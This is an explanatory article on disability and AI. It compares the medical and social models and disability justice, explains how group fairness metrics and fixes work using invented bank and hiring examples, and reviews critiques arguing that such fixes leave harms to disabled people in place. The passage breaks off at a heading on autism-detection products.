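# Disability, AI and the limits of technical fairness fixes

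## Disability, accessibility and what a technical fairness fix does

Disabled people use artificial intelligence (AI) and are also subject to decisions made with it. A blind person may use it to read a label. An employer may use it to sort job applications, including those from disabled people, and a state agency may use it to work out how many hours of home care someone gets. Researchers have found that such systems often work worse for disabled people than for others, or treat them worse. Engineers have mostly responded with technical fairness fixes, which change a system's data, model or decision threshold to reduce measured differences between groups. Since about 2018, disabled scholars, accessibility researchers and their allies have argued that such a fix can work exactly as intended and still leave much of the harm in place.

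The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.3 billion people, roughly 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Cripping AI* and conclude that disabled people may be the largest and most varied minority, one that anyone can join through illness, injury or age. Any such total depends on what counts as a disability, which people have argued about for fifty years.

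### The medical and social models

The Science Writer's *The Social Model of Disability* describes a woman who uses a motorised wheelchair and cannot get into her lawyer's office for an appointment, because the historic building has stone steps and no ramp. It uses the scene to ask whether her body or the building disables her.

The medical model locates disability in a person's body. If a woman can't climb steps because she is paralysed, the remedy is to treat the paralysis or, failing that, to compensate her for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, hardly anyone defends this view outright. Doctors, bioethicists and philosophers slip into it when they overlook how much a person's surroundings affect what she can do.

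On the social model, a woman who misses an appointment because she can't climb the steps is disabled by the building. A ramp would let her keep the appointment without any change to her legs. The classic statement of this view comes from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people that met the Disability Alliance in November 1975 to argue about strategy. In UPIAS and the Disability Alliance's *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), the Union distinguishes impairment from disability, which people often treat as the same thing. An impairment is a fact about a body, such as a missing limb or an organ that works badly. Disability is the disadvantage that people with impairments suffer because society takes little or no account of them. The Union gives the example of people with mild visual impairments, who wear glasses and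 are neither excluded nor poorer than their neighbours.

The definition had a practical purpose. The Alliance was campaigning for a state income for disabled people. The Union welcomed the money but regarded poverty as a symptom of how work, schooling, transport and housing were organised, which a campaign run by experts for better benefits would not change. Peter Townsend, for the Alliance, answered that it was worth getting many organisations to agree on one issue and moving on to others later. The Union had already written into the principles for the meeting that disabled people should take control of their own lives, and that professionals who want to help should commit themselves to that. Much of the later dispute about AI is also between a narrow, measurable improvement and a change in who runs things.

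Philosophers distinguish two versions of the social model, and the steps illustrate both. If the owner would rather not have clients in wheelchairs, the woman belongs to a minority facing discrimination, and the obvious answer is civil rights law. If nobody meant to exclude her and the architect just pictured a client who walks, the problem is a mismatch between the building and the range of people who might want to enter it, and the answer is to redesign the building. The mismatch version carries over easily to software. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) adopt the social model in *DisaBench*, a set of tests for disability-related harm in language models, and count computational environments among those that can disable a person.

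Another way to deal with steps is to invent a wheelchair that climbs them, which leaves the steps in place. The design strategist Liz Jackson calls such inventions "disability dongles". *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) explains the term as high-tech solutions that bypass serious needs for access to infrastructure and institutions.

The most common objection to the social model is that a ramp does not relieve pain. Crow (1992), in *Renewing The Social Model Of Disability*, raised it from inside the movement, as a disabled woman who credited the model with changing her life. She argued that campaigners were so afraid of the old view of disability as personal tragedy that they pretended impairment played no part in their experience. But pain, fatigue, depression and chronic illness are a constant part of many disabled people's lives, and would remain if every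 barrier were removed. She thought this made the disability movement different from movements against racism or sexism, since skin colour and sex are not unpleasant in themselves. Because of the silence about impairment, people whose impairments hurt could not talk about them with other disabled people, and the movement lost their contributions.

Crow wanted to keep the model. She wrote that it had never implied that impairment doesn't count, and that activists had misread it. She wanted an account of how impairment and disability interact. A ramp that is too steep can cause pain or a new impairment, and a disabled woman who cannot enter a health centre will not get screened there. Someone whose impairment disappears may also go on being disabled, because a bad education still counts against her when she looks for work.

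Some philosophers defend the British model along similar lines, arguing that it only reserves the word "disability" for exclusion and does not imply that impairments are unimportant. Livesley (2025), in *Disability as Subordination*, likewise finds that the social model commits its adherents to less than people often think. This seems right as a reading of the Union's text, which defines impairment with some care, but it does not quite answer Crow's complaint, which was about what a movement had stopped discussing. Other critics doubt that impairment is purely biological. Being unusually short is more likely to count as an impairment than being unusually tall, partly because people build things for those of average height.

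The models affect where people look first, but neither determines what anyone ought to do. We can know that the steps keep the woman out without knowing who should pay for the ramp, and in some cases medical treatment may be the quickest way to escape discrimination.

### Ableism, and three aims that are easy to confuse

Whittaker and colleagues define ableism as discrimination in favour of non-disabled people or against disabled people. Disability scholars also use the word for the often less deliberate assumption that non-disabled bodies and minds are the standard. An architect can design an entrance with stone steps on that assumption without disliking disabled people. The literary scholar Robert McRuer uses the phrase "compulsory able-bodiedness" for the resulting pressure on people to approximate the able-bodied ideal or risk being pushed to the margins.

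People who want to reduce ableism in technology may have quite different goals. Suppose a bank takes loan applications through a website and scores them by computer. Accessibility concerns whether a blind customer can use the site, for instance whether her screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud, can find every field and the submit button. Non-discrimination concerns whether the bank, once she has applied, refuses her where it would have approved a sighted applicant equally likely to repay. Disability justice concerns power, including who decided that a gap in employment should count against an applicant and whether disabled customers could get that rule changed.

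Success at one of these does not bring the others. A website that works perfectly with screen readers may simply deliver more disabled applicants to a scoring model that marks them down. A model with spotless statistics is no use to someone who cannot finish the form, and she will not show up in the statistics either, because the bank only scores completed applications. (The law adds accommodation, a change made for one person so that she can take part on equal terms, which matters most in hiring.)

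AI researchers often use "accessible" more broadly, for any system that disabled people can use or that meets their needs. They pursue accessibility by collecting more representative data, designing with disabled people and testing how well models perform for them. Tang and colleagues regard this as progress but point out that relatively few projects examine who sets a system's goals or who decides which labels in the data are correct. Disability justice starts from such questions about power.

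In 2005 Patty Berne, Mia Mingus and Stacey Milbern began discussing a "second wave" of disability rights, and the term "disability justice" came from these discussions. All three were queer disabled activists of colour from radical movements that did not systematically address ableism. Leroy Moore, Eli Clare and Sebastian Margaret soon joined them. In *Disability Justice*, a draft written for a 2015 summit, Berne credits the older American movement with winning civil rights and advancing independent living, but criticises it for organising around disability alone, centring white people's experiences and people with mobility impairments, and relying on lawsuits and a disability bureaucracy at the expense of a broad popular movement. In Berne's view, it best served people who could get what they needed through the law and overlooked others, including disabled immigrants, prisoners and homeless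 people.

Berne sets out ten principles, and *10 Principles of Disability Justice* restates them in plain language. It comes from Sins Invalid, the performance project where Berne developed the framework. The first principle, intersectionality, is that people have many identities at once, and that race, class or immigration status changes what disability is like. Leadership of the most impacted means that those who live under a system lead the work against it, ahead of academics and experts. Anti-capitalist politics means rejecting the idea that a person's worth depends on how much she can produce, and cross-movement solidarity ties the cause to others, such as racial justice and prison abolition. Recognising wholeness means valuing disabled people as they are. Sustainability means working at a pace that bodies can keep up. Cross-disability solidarity includes people whom disability politics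 has often left out, such as those with intellectual disabilities and survivors of psychiatric treatment. Interdependence means meeting one another's needs without always turning to the state, whose help tends to extend its control. Collective access makes access needs a shared responsibility and nothing to be ashamed of. The last principle, collective liberation, is the goal of the rest, a movement that leaves nobody behind.

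Readers can reject the anti-capitalism and still take seriously the demand that those most affected should lead, the principle that bears most directly on how people build AI. Berne would probably object to separating the two, having written that nobody can stop a single gear of the machine and that the whole machine has to go. Berne also complains about people who attach the word "justice" to services and access audits without changing the process or the goal.

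### How a fairness fix works

Fairness fixes address non-discrimination, and they begin with a measurement. In the bank example, A is the group an applicant belongs to, with A=1 for disabled applicants and A=0 for everyone else. Y is whether the applicant would repay the loan, with Y=1 if they would and Y=0 if not. Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the system's decision, 1 to approve and 0 to refuse. The expression P(Ŷ=1 | A=1) is the probability of approval among disabled applicants, where the bar means "given that".

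A group fairness metric compares such probabilities across groups. One common standard, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

Another, equalised odds, requires equal error rates. There are two kinds of error, so it takes two equations:

P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, A=1)

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=1)

The upper equation covers people the bank refused who would have repaid, and the lower one covers people it approved who would not have repaid. Invented figures show how the standards differ.

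| | Non-disabled applicants | Disabled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 100 |
| Would repay | 600 | 50 |
| Would repay, approved | 540 | 35 |
| Would not repay, approved | 40 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 40% |
| Good borrowers refused | 10% | 30% |
| Bad borrowers approved | 10% | 10% |

The bank's approval rate is 18 percentage points lower for disabled applicants than for other applicants, and it wrongly refuses disabled applicants three times as often. Its engineers can change the data, the training or the approval threshold. *Disability and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Vogt, 2025), a review of medical AI, lists fixes of all three kinds.

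The problem may be in the data. If few past loans went to disabled people, their records are outliers, cases unlike most of the model's training data. The engineers can collect more of these records or reweight the ones they have, for example by counting each one ten times.

They can also change the training. A model learns by adjusting itself to make one number, the loss, as small as possible, and normally the loss measures only how wrong its predictions are. The engineers can add a penalty for the gap between the groups:

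loss = prediction error + λ × gap

Developers choose the weight λ (lambda), which sets how much accuracy they will give up for a narrower gap between groups. In a different method, adversarial training, they train a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and train the first model to make those predictions fail.

Another fix leaves the model alone and moves the threshold. If the bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more, it could approve disabled applicants from 55. Some good borrowers it used to refuse would then get loans, but so would some people who will not repay, because both groups include people who score between 55 and 60. Closing the gap in wrongful refusals between disabled and non-disabled applicants can therefore open a gap in wrongful approvals.

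Suppose the repair fully succeeds. The bank now approves 45 of the 50 disabled applicants who would repay, and still only 5 of the 50 who would not. Both error rates match those of the non-disabled group. The selection rate has risen to 50%, still below the non-disabled group's 58%, because in this example a smaller share of disabled applicants would repay. To reach 58%, the bank would have to approve eight more people, at least three of whom would default, and the error rates would no longer match. Whenever the groups differ in this way, a system can meet both standards only if its decisions carry no information about who will repay. Vogt cites the general result, that no system can satisfy every criterion of fairness at once, as the "impossibility theorem". Somebody therefore has to choose which criteria to meet. Neither standard addresses why fewer disabled applicants could repay, which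 the Union would have traced to their exclusion from work.

All of this arithmetic requires A, so the bank can measure the gap only if it knows which applicants are disabled. That usually depends on people being willing to disclose it. The arithmetic also treats blind, deaf, autistic and chronically ill applicants as one group with one average. Because this population is so varied, Vogt favours individual fairness, the rule that similar people should get similar outcomes, though someone must then decide which people are similar.

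### How much fairness research has concerned disability

The available counts suggest that very little research on algorithmic fairness focuses on disability. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, collected 1,570 papers from computer science and law and found eight that focused on discrimination against disabled people, about half of one per cent. They labelled papers from titles and abstracts alone and counted a group only where it was the specific focus, so they will have missed some papers that discuss disability in passing. Most fairness papers don't focus on any particular group. Even in 2023, only around 10% did, most often on a group defined by race or gender.

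In a newer and broader review, *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) looked for work from 2019 to 2023 on any harm that algorithms do to disabled people, and kept 76 of 423 publications. The two reviews counted different things, so the difference between their totals is not evidence that the research grew. Only 12 of the 76 publications came from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on fairness and ethics in AI. Most of the others came from journals and conferences on accessibility and human-computer interaction.

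Even research on fairness in health AI gives disability little attention. Vogt searched for papers on the subject, with "disability" or "impairment" among the search terms, and found that only 17 of the 66 that qualified gave disability a paragraph or more. An earlier review by El Morr and colleagues, which Vogt cites, covered research on AI and disability. Among the studies it reviewed, none that built an AI model had measured or discussed the model's bias.

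## The argument that fairness fixes are not enough

The dispute began with a request for more fairness work. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018) noted that researchers had found gender, race and age discrimination in machine-learning models but had not yet looked for discrimination against disabled people. Trewin, who worked on accessibility at IBM, asked developers to collect data from disabled people, involve them in design, run the standard bias tests where they had the necessary information, and document the results. Trewin also explained that those tests would work badly because disability takes too many forms to be treated as a single variable, many people have good reasons to hide it, and machine learning handles unusual cases poorly. Much of the later critique expands on these problems, although Trewin took them as reasons to improve the methods.

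Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) proposed a research programme in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*. They went through several kinds of AI, predicted which disabled people each might fail, and called on researchers to gather data, test the predictions and build more inclusive algorithms.

Other writers were by then doubting that fairness was the right goal. In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argued that fairness research had inherited the weaknesses of American anti-discrimination law, drawing mostly on race and gender, with a few examples from disability. In October 2019 Bennett and Keyes applied the argument to disabled people directly in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* They shared many of Trewin's concerns but called it "highly dangerous" to put fairness at the centre of discussions about disability and AI. A fairness test, as they describe it, compares similar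 cases that differ only in disability and treats any gap in outcomes as a fault of implementation, which better data or better handling of outliers should fix. Such a test does not address whatever put disabled people at a disadvantage in the first place. They illustrate this with software that diagnoses autism and software that describes the world to blind people. They want justice instead, by which they mean repairing past harm, making AI more accountable and sometimes withholding a system altogether.

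The report by Whittaker and colleagues came out a month later. It grew out of a workshop that the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, held in March 2019 with the university's Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft. Its main argument is that AI can harm disabled people even when it works as its designers intended, because those who already hold power often use it for their own ends. Bennett co-wrote the report, as did Meredith Ringel Morris, who had co-written the research programme with Guo, so there was some overlap between the people who wanted better data and those who doubted that it would help.

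Tang and colleagues' 2026 version of the argument goes furthest in describing an alternative. They use "crip", a slur that disabled people have reclaimed, as a verb. To crip AI is to expose the assumptions about normal bodies and minds built into it, and to rebuild it around disabled people's experience. The first of their three tenets, "expose disability politics", means examining how AI practices mark some people as disabled, and questioning goals such as training autistic people to imitate everyone else. The second, "honor cripistemologies" (from "crip" and "epistemology"), means treating what disabled people know as knowledge, and no longer taking non-disabled perception as the correct answer. One of their examples is Tony Iommi, the Black Sabbath guitarist who lost two fingertips. He made covers for his fingers, altered his strings and changed his technique, and many people trace the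 sound of heavy metal to these changes. The third, "respect crip labor", means recognising the work disabled people do to make a system usable, such as supplying extra recordings so that a personalised model will work for them.

This literature relies mainly on four claims: that disability is too varied to be one category, that models learn the average and fail outliers however much data they get, that giving people equal shares of something does not give them equal opportunities, and that a fair system can still serve an unjust purpose. One of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right.

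### One category for many disabilities

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and uses software to choose 200 people for interview.

| Applicants | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Disabled, all | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Disabled, with mobility impairments | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Disabled, Deaf or with speech impairments | 40 | 2 | 5% |

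The software satisfies demographic parity because it selects 20% of disabled applicants and 20% of everyone else. But it selects applicants who are Deaf or have a speech impairment at a quarter of the rate for non-disabled applicants. Software that scores recorded spoken answers could easily produce this pattern. It would not disadvantage most wheelchair users, and their good results would offset the bad ones in the average. An employer could even close a gap between disabled and non-disabled applicants by selecting more wheelchair users, without changing the part of the software that harms applicants who are Deaf or have a speech impairment.

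Trewin warned about this, and Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* that disability requires a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics. But the example also suggests an obvious remedy, which is to test smaller groups. If each of the 40 Deaf or speech-impaired applicants had an independent 20% chance of selection, the employer would select eight of them on average, and two or fewer less than 1% of the time. Splitting the category has therefore turned up good evidence of a problem that the average concealed. Computer scientists have developed methods for checking a system in this way across very many combinations of characteristics.

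The difficulty is that the groups soon become too small. Suppose five of the 40 applicants talk through a speech-generating device, and the software rejects them all. That looks damning, but five people who each had a 20% chance would all fail about a third of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If the software had selected one of the five, the rate would have been 20% and the system would have looked perfect. Each applicant changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The employer would need at least 14 such applicants, all rejected, before the probability of that result arising by chance fell below the conventional 5%. A milder disadvantage would take many more applicants to detect. The number of groups also grows much faster than the number of people. Ten impairments that a person may or may not have make 1,024 possible combinations, more than ten for every disabled applicant in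 the example. An auditor who tested them all would also find some alarming results by chance.

One way round this is to pool the records. A company that sells the same software to 200 employers may have records of a thousand applicants who use speech-generating devices, even if each employer has seen only five. Pooling would be a real improvement, but only if the applicants had said what devices they use. In a field experiment that Trewin cites, cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither was likely to affect productivity in the job. Applicants who expect the worst treatment presumably have the least incentive to disclose a disability, and American law bars employers from asking them about it. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* describes self-reported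 demographic data in general as often incomplete, unreliable and unrepresentative, partly because people have little incentive to supply it.

The employer could also stop relying on selection rates. Trewin suggests testing individual fairness by running many invented disabled applicants through the system. This doesn't require knowing which real applicants are disabled, but it does require a measure of how similar applicants are, and a seemingly neutral one, such as the time taken on a test, can reintroduce the discrimination. A simpler test is to ask a person with a speech-generating device to take the interview. If the software can't understand her, the employer has found the problem without waiting for 14 rejections. Accessibility practitioners routinely test this way, and it suits rare disabilities much better than statistics do.

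Another problem is that some disabilities fluctuate. Whittaker and colleagues point out that the effects of asthma, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder can come and go, even within a day. An employer who records a diagnosis once may therefore be wrong about the condition's effects by the time of the interview. The researchers doubt that adding categories to a dataset would ensure it represents disabled people, and they worry that trying to do so would increase surveillance.

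This seems right about diagnoses, but it proves less than it might appear to. According to the same report, race and gender are not fixed essences either, yet few people conclude that nobody should measure racial discrimination. In 2018, 19% of disabled adults in the United States had a job, against 66% of adults without a disability. Lundgard's *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020) cites these figures as a sign of substantial barriers to work, and they are informative even though the category "disabled" groups together people with little in common. Because disability is so varied, passing a group test does not show that a system is fair, but a failed test still deserves attention.

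Hoffmann has another objection to finer subgroups, which having more applicants would not resolve. Testing which combinations of characteristics do badly takes the characteristics as given, when the point should be to understand how institutions produce and rank categories. In the table above, for example, Deaf people and people with speech impairments share a row because the software scores speech. If the employer switched to written answers, there would be little reason to group them together, and some Deaf applicants whose first language is a sign language might belong in a new row with other people who write in a second language. This is to be expected on the social model, since the interview is part of what disables them. An auditor therefore has to examine how the system works to know which groups to count.

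### Averages and outliers

The disability scholar Jutta Treviranus tested models for guiding self-driving cars on footage of a friend who often propels herself backwards in her wheelchair. In the account that Whittaker and colleagues quote, all the models would have run her over. Treviranus was told that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she returned to test more advanced models, they too would have run her friend over, but with greater confidence. Treviranus presumed that they had learned from the average wheelchair that wheelchairs move in the opposite direction.

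A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how more data could have that effect. Suppose a model has seen n wheelchairs, all of them moving in the direction their users face. The rule puts the probability that the next one will do the same at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is about 92% after ten wheelchairs and 99.99% after 10,000. Training on more wheelchairs has made the model more dangerous to the one woman who uses hers differently. Real driving models are far more complicated, but they are also trained to reduce their average error, which a mistake about one person in 10,000 barely affects.

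Whittaker and colleagues infer that no amount of additional data can solve the problem, because more data only reinforces the norm and makes those outside it more remote. This holds for more data of the same kind, but it is too strong as a general claim. If developers added footage of 1,000 people pushing themselves backwards to the 10,000 ordinary cases, a model that always predicted forward motion would be wrong about 9% of the time, and training would favour one that used the direction of pushing to predict motion. Nothing in Treviranus's account suggests that anyone had tried this. The account dates from 2018 and gives no number of models or trials, so although it illustrates well how a system can improve on average while getting worse for someone, it is poor evidence about what cars do now.

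Targeted data has sometimes worked. Trewin recalls that after researchers found face-analysis systems making far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM balanced its training data and reduced the disparity about tenfold. Recordings from disabled speakers have also improved some speech recognition systems. But Trewin cautions that more varied data can make some models worse overall, and developers may then need a separate model for a group such as deaf speakers.

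The more defensible form of the argument is that developers can only collect data on people they have thought to include. They can film people who push themselves backwards because Treviranus told them about her friend, but someone else may do something that nobody has thought of. Trewin accepts that there will always be outliers, however representative the data becomes. Tang and colleagues also note that systems which adapt to an individual often require extra work from disabled people, who have to record data and help tune the model, while people whose speech the standard product already recognises do not.

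Trewin's own answer is to build systems that recognise outliers and handle them sensibly. For a car, that could mean slowing down for anything it can't identify. The death of Elaine Herzberg, hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle, suggests how much this might matter. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and then kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" and back, then to bicycle, to "other" and to bicycle again. Whittaker and colleagues ask whether a wheelchair or a scooter would have caused similar confusion, which the crash can't show. But a car that brakes whenever it can't classify an object doesn't have to recognise a wheelchair to brake for one. This is also a technical fix, but it differs from balancing the data or equalising error rates, and the objection about averages has little force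 against it.

Braking carries over less well to decisions about people, where the equivalent is to pass an unusual application to a person, who may be slower and is not always fairer. The disability scholar Karen Nakamura points out that human drivers constantly hit wheelchair users and then explain that they didn't see them. Nakamura suspects that the people who train the cars' vision systems may overlook wheelchair users in the same way, in which case more footage would contain the same mistake.

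Nakamura also describes what being an outlier is like in more ordinary dealings with machines. In the Turing test, a computer counts as intelligent if it can persuade someone that it is human. In a "reverse Turing test", a person has to persuade a computer that she is human, or the right sort of human, by behaving as it expects. A common example is the puzzle a website makes visitors solve to prove they are not robots, which some disabled people can't do. Whittaker and colleagues mention disabled workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who lose work because they can't solve these puzzles or because they work slowly, which the platform's clients take as a sign of spam. Similarly, according to *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021), various biometric identification systems fail to recognise disabled people because they were trained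 on examples from people without disabilities.

Engineers could relax the speed limit for everyone, as the bank in the earlier example could lower its threshold, but this would let in more spam. Or they could give workers another way to prove their honesty. The second option would cost more to build but wouldn't require accepting more spam to include disabled workers, and engineers could arrive at it by asking why they were using speed to judge honesty.

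### Equal shares and real opportunities

Philosophers had a version of this argument long before machine learning. John Rawls, whose theory of justice is popular with fairness researchers, held that we should judge how well off people are by their shares of "primary goods", such as income, rights, liberties and opportunities. In a 1979 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen objected that Rawls was looking at goods instead of what goods do for people. Two people with the same income are not equally well off if one has to spend much of hers getting around a city that was not built for her. Sen proposed looking at capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to be and do things they value, such as travelling to work or talking with friends.

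Lundgard argues that the objection applies to fair machine learning. Any principle for sharing things out has a measure, which is what people get, and a rule for how much each person should get. Equal accuracy across groups, for example, uses accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule. A "fairness metric" combines the two, which makes it easy to argue about the rule without questioning the measure.

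Lundgard's main example is an online job platform that invites promising candidates to take a timed test. Suppose, charitably, that its algorithm corrects for past discrimination by sending extra invitations to disabled people. A blind candidate accepts an invitation and finds that the test doesn't work with her screen reader. By the platform's measure she has had her fair share of opportunity, and sending her a second test would not help. Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Researchers who gave speakers of African-American English more accurate text predictions assumed that the speakers would want them, though some might find it insulting for a phone to finish their sentences in dialect. The study's human testers were anonymous online workers, whom the researchers asked to respond as if they spoke African-American English.

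A defender of fairness metrics can reply that the platform should compare job offers instead of invitations. The inaccessible test would then show up as a low rate of offers to blind candidates, provided that there were enough of them and they had disclosed their disability. Lundgard anticipates this reply and says that the capability objection would apply again to whatever the platform counted instead. He is right, because a job offer is not much use to someone who can't get into the office. But the reply is better than he allows, because each step towards what people want removes some of the injustice, and measuring offers comes a good deal closer to that than measuring invitations.

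Another option is to keep resources as the measure but give disabled people more than an equal share. Capability theorists answer that money does not always get a person past a barrier, for instance when an employer refuses to modify a workplace, and that compensation can be demeaning if it implies that disabled people should be pitied. Redistributing resources is not enough to repair stigma and exclusion, because these are relations between people.

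Rawls's defenders have a more troublesome reply, which is that claims of injustice need a standard everyone can understand and check. Anyone can compare two incomes or two selection rates. But an official comparing what two people are really able to do needs a lot of information about their bodies and circumstances, and may still not be able to say which of them is worse off. This is a serious problem for disabled people, because a more sensitive measure requires them to disclose more, perhaps to the very employer or agency that might misuse the information.

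Capability theorists say that a somewhat rougher comparison is a price worth paying, and that a measure can be public in another sense if the people it affects take part in choosing it. They can also point to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which rates countries on health, education and income together, as evidence that people can put the approach into practice. Lundgard adapts a five-step procedure for AI:

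1. Together with the people the system affects, choose the capabilities that matter, such as finishing the test or reaching a human recruiter.
2. Choose indicators for each one, which may be numbers, ratings or written testimony.
3. Convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1, unless it makes more sense to leave them as words.
4. Combine them into an overall measure, for example by averaging.
5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, and then raise the minimum.

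Averaging the capability scores can hide a problem, much as the overall selection rate did. Suppose blind candidates score 0.3 for finishing the test, 0.9 for reaching a recruiter and 0.6 for being able to challenge a result, while sighted candidates score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Both groups average 0.6, so a platform could report equal capabilities although most blind candidates can't finish the test. Better access to a recruiter doesn't make up for that. It would be safer to set a minimum for each capability. This also fits the capability approach, since its theorists insist that these goods can't all be weighed on one scale.

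Lundgard thinks that engineers who borrowed one of Rawls's principles for a text-messaging app took it out of the theory and used it in a setting it was not meant for, though he does not claim to have refuted Rawls. The lesson about measurement holds either way, and accessibility testers already knew much of it. They watch whether a blind person can fill in a form instead of asking how many blind people received it.

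### Fair systems and unjust purposes

From 1952 to 1973, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed homosexuality as a disorder. Suppose a computer program in 1970 had applied the manual equally accurately to men and women and to Black and white patients, meeting the standard of equalised odds across these groups. It would still have diagnosed a disorder where there was none, and adjusting its error rates would not have helped. The listing ended after sustained protest by gay activists. Whittaker and colleagues use this history to warn that AI systems may entrench today's categories of ability and make them harder to protest against.

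*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) raises a similar question about COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and machine learning, asks what we should think if the journalists had found no difference. People would still have had reason to ask whether a state may lock someone up for a crime she has not committed yet. Once the racial disparity was discovered, most of the attention went to comparing defendants rather than to what the state owes any of them.

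Even a useless system can be fair in the statistical sense. If the employer with 1,000 applicants had drawn 200 names from a hat instead of using its software, every group would have had the same expected selection and error rates. Narayanan suspects that some hiring products are not much better than this, and calls them elaborate random number generators. Their makers advertise that the products have passed bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. Applicants still have to perform for the machine. Narayanan thinks this demeans them whatever the rates are, and it is hard to see which group metric could capture that.

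Hoffmann gives the most systematic account of why fairness research overlooks such questions, and identifies three limits. The first is a preoccupation with bad actors. American courts have tended to require victims of discrimination to identify a blameworthy individual and show a narrow chain of cause and effect, which leaves wider social conditions out of the case. Fairness researchers often blame bad data or a bad algorithm instead of a bad actor, but they still look for a single faulty part.

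The next limit Hoffmann identifies is that fairness work tends to consider one characteristic at a time and to look only at disadvantage. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed how considering one characteristic at a time led Black women to lose discrimination cases in American courts, which compared them with Black men in race cases and with white women in sex cases. Engineers who look only at disadvantage may ask why Deaf applicants score badly in a video interview but never ask why fluent speech earns anyone points.

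The remaining limit is a focus on certain goods, namely rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann gives the example of a building without wheelchair access, which imposes a standard of mobility on everyone and so affects what people can do with the goods they have. Insults to people's dignity are also hard to account for in these terms, since a company can repay lost money more easily than it can undo a humiliation.

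Bennett and Keyes list four limits when they retell the argument. They say fairness tries to raise disadvantaged people up without saying what will happen to the privileges of the powerful, depends on traits that someone can define clearly, deals with one identity at a time, and ties injustice to particular goods such as jobs. They leave out bad actors and make the need for clear definitions, which matters especially for disability, a separate limit. The main point in both versions is that a fairness test compares people within a hierarchy and can't call that hierarchy into question.

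An engineer might accept all of this and still not know what to change. If someone tells her that Deaf applicants are getting interviews at a quarter of the usual rate, she knows what to measure and can tell when she has finished. A call for "justice" doesn't tell her either of those things. Bennett and Keyes conclude by asking everyone to examine the social structures they take part in, which is too general to serve as a specification. Tang and colleagues describe their tenets as a "generative framework rather than a prescriptive method". A vague demand may also be easier to satisfy on paper than a numerical target, because a company can announce that it respects disabled ways of knowing and nobody can audit that claim.

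The critics do make some definite demands. Tang and colleagues want human help to be available when an AI system fails. Narayanan wants people to be able to get an explanation of a decision and appeal against it. As an example of the harm done when people can't appeal, he cites an automated system that the Dutch authorities used in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. He thinks decision-makers resist such protections because they require staff, whose wages automation was supposed to save. A right of appeal is as easy to check as an error rate, but an engineer usually can't grant one. Many of the demands that sound empty when made to engineers make good sense when made to their employers or to legislatures.

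The critics are less clear about who should settle disagreements over what justice requires. Narayanan believes that scholars cannot settle how far a company should go to make up for past injustice, and that advocates have to win over the public. Disability justice holds that the people most affected by a system should lead, but they are a minority and may want things that the majority would not vote to pay for. They also disagree among themselves, as Crow's quarrel with her own movement over pain showed. Putting disabled people in charge of a system's aims would be a large change, and probably a good one in many cases, but people would still have to argue about what those aims should be.

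Some critics also argue that small repairs do harm because they reduce the pressure for large ones. Hoffmann (2020) writes that "inclusion" gives the technology industry a ready-made story of improvement, in which companies apologise and promise to do better without risking their larger plans. The publicity that hiring vendors got from their bias audits fits this description. But Narayanan, who is sympathetic to the claim, concedes that it is hard to test, and people who work on disability don't generally act as if they believe it. For example, the review *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity* says technical safeguards are insufficient on their own, but still recommends collecting datasets that include disabled people.

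Narayanan lists a few cases in which pressure over fairness clearly achieved something, though he thinks there are not many more. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, a British police force changed a tool that had flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, and Amazon scrapped a program for screening CVs after it turned out to be biased against women. Still, the finding of statistical bias led Amazon to withhold a system, which is one of the things Bennett and Keyes hoped a demand for justice would make possible.

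## Detecting autism by computer

Bennett and Keyes chose software that diagnoses autism as their first example of a system that better data would not fix. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour. They watch a child and question the parents, looking for difficulties with social communication together with repetitive behaviour or unusually narrow interests. To automate this, developers gather videos, eye-tracking data or questionnaire answers from many children, label each child with the clinicians' diagnosis, and train a model to reproduce the labels. In 2019 this was mostly research, but by 2026 American clinicians could prescribe at least two products that work this way.

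### Two products in clinical use

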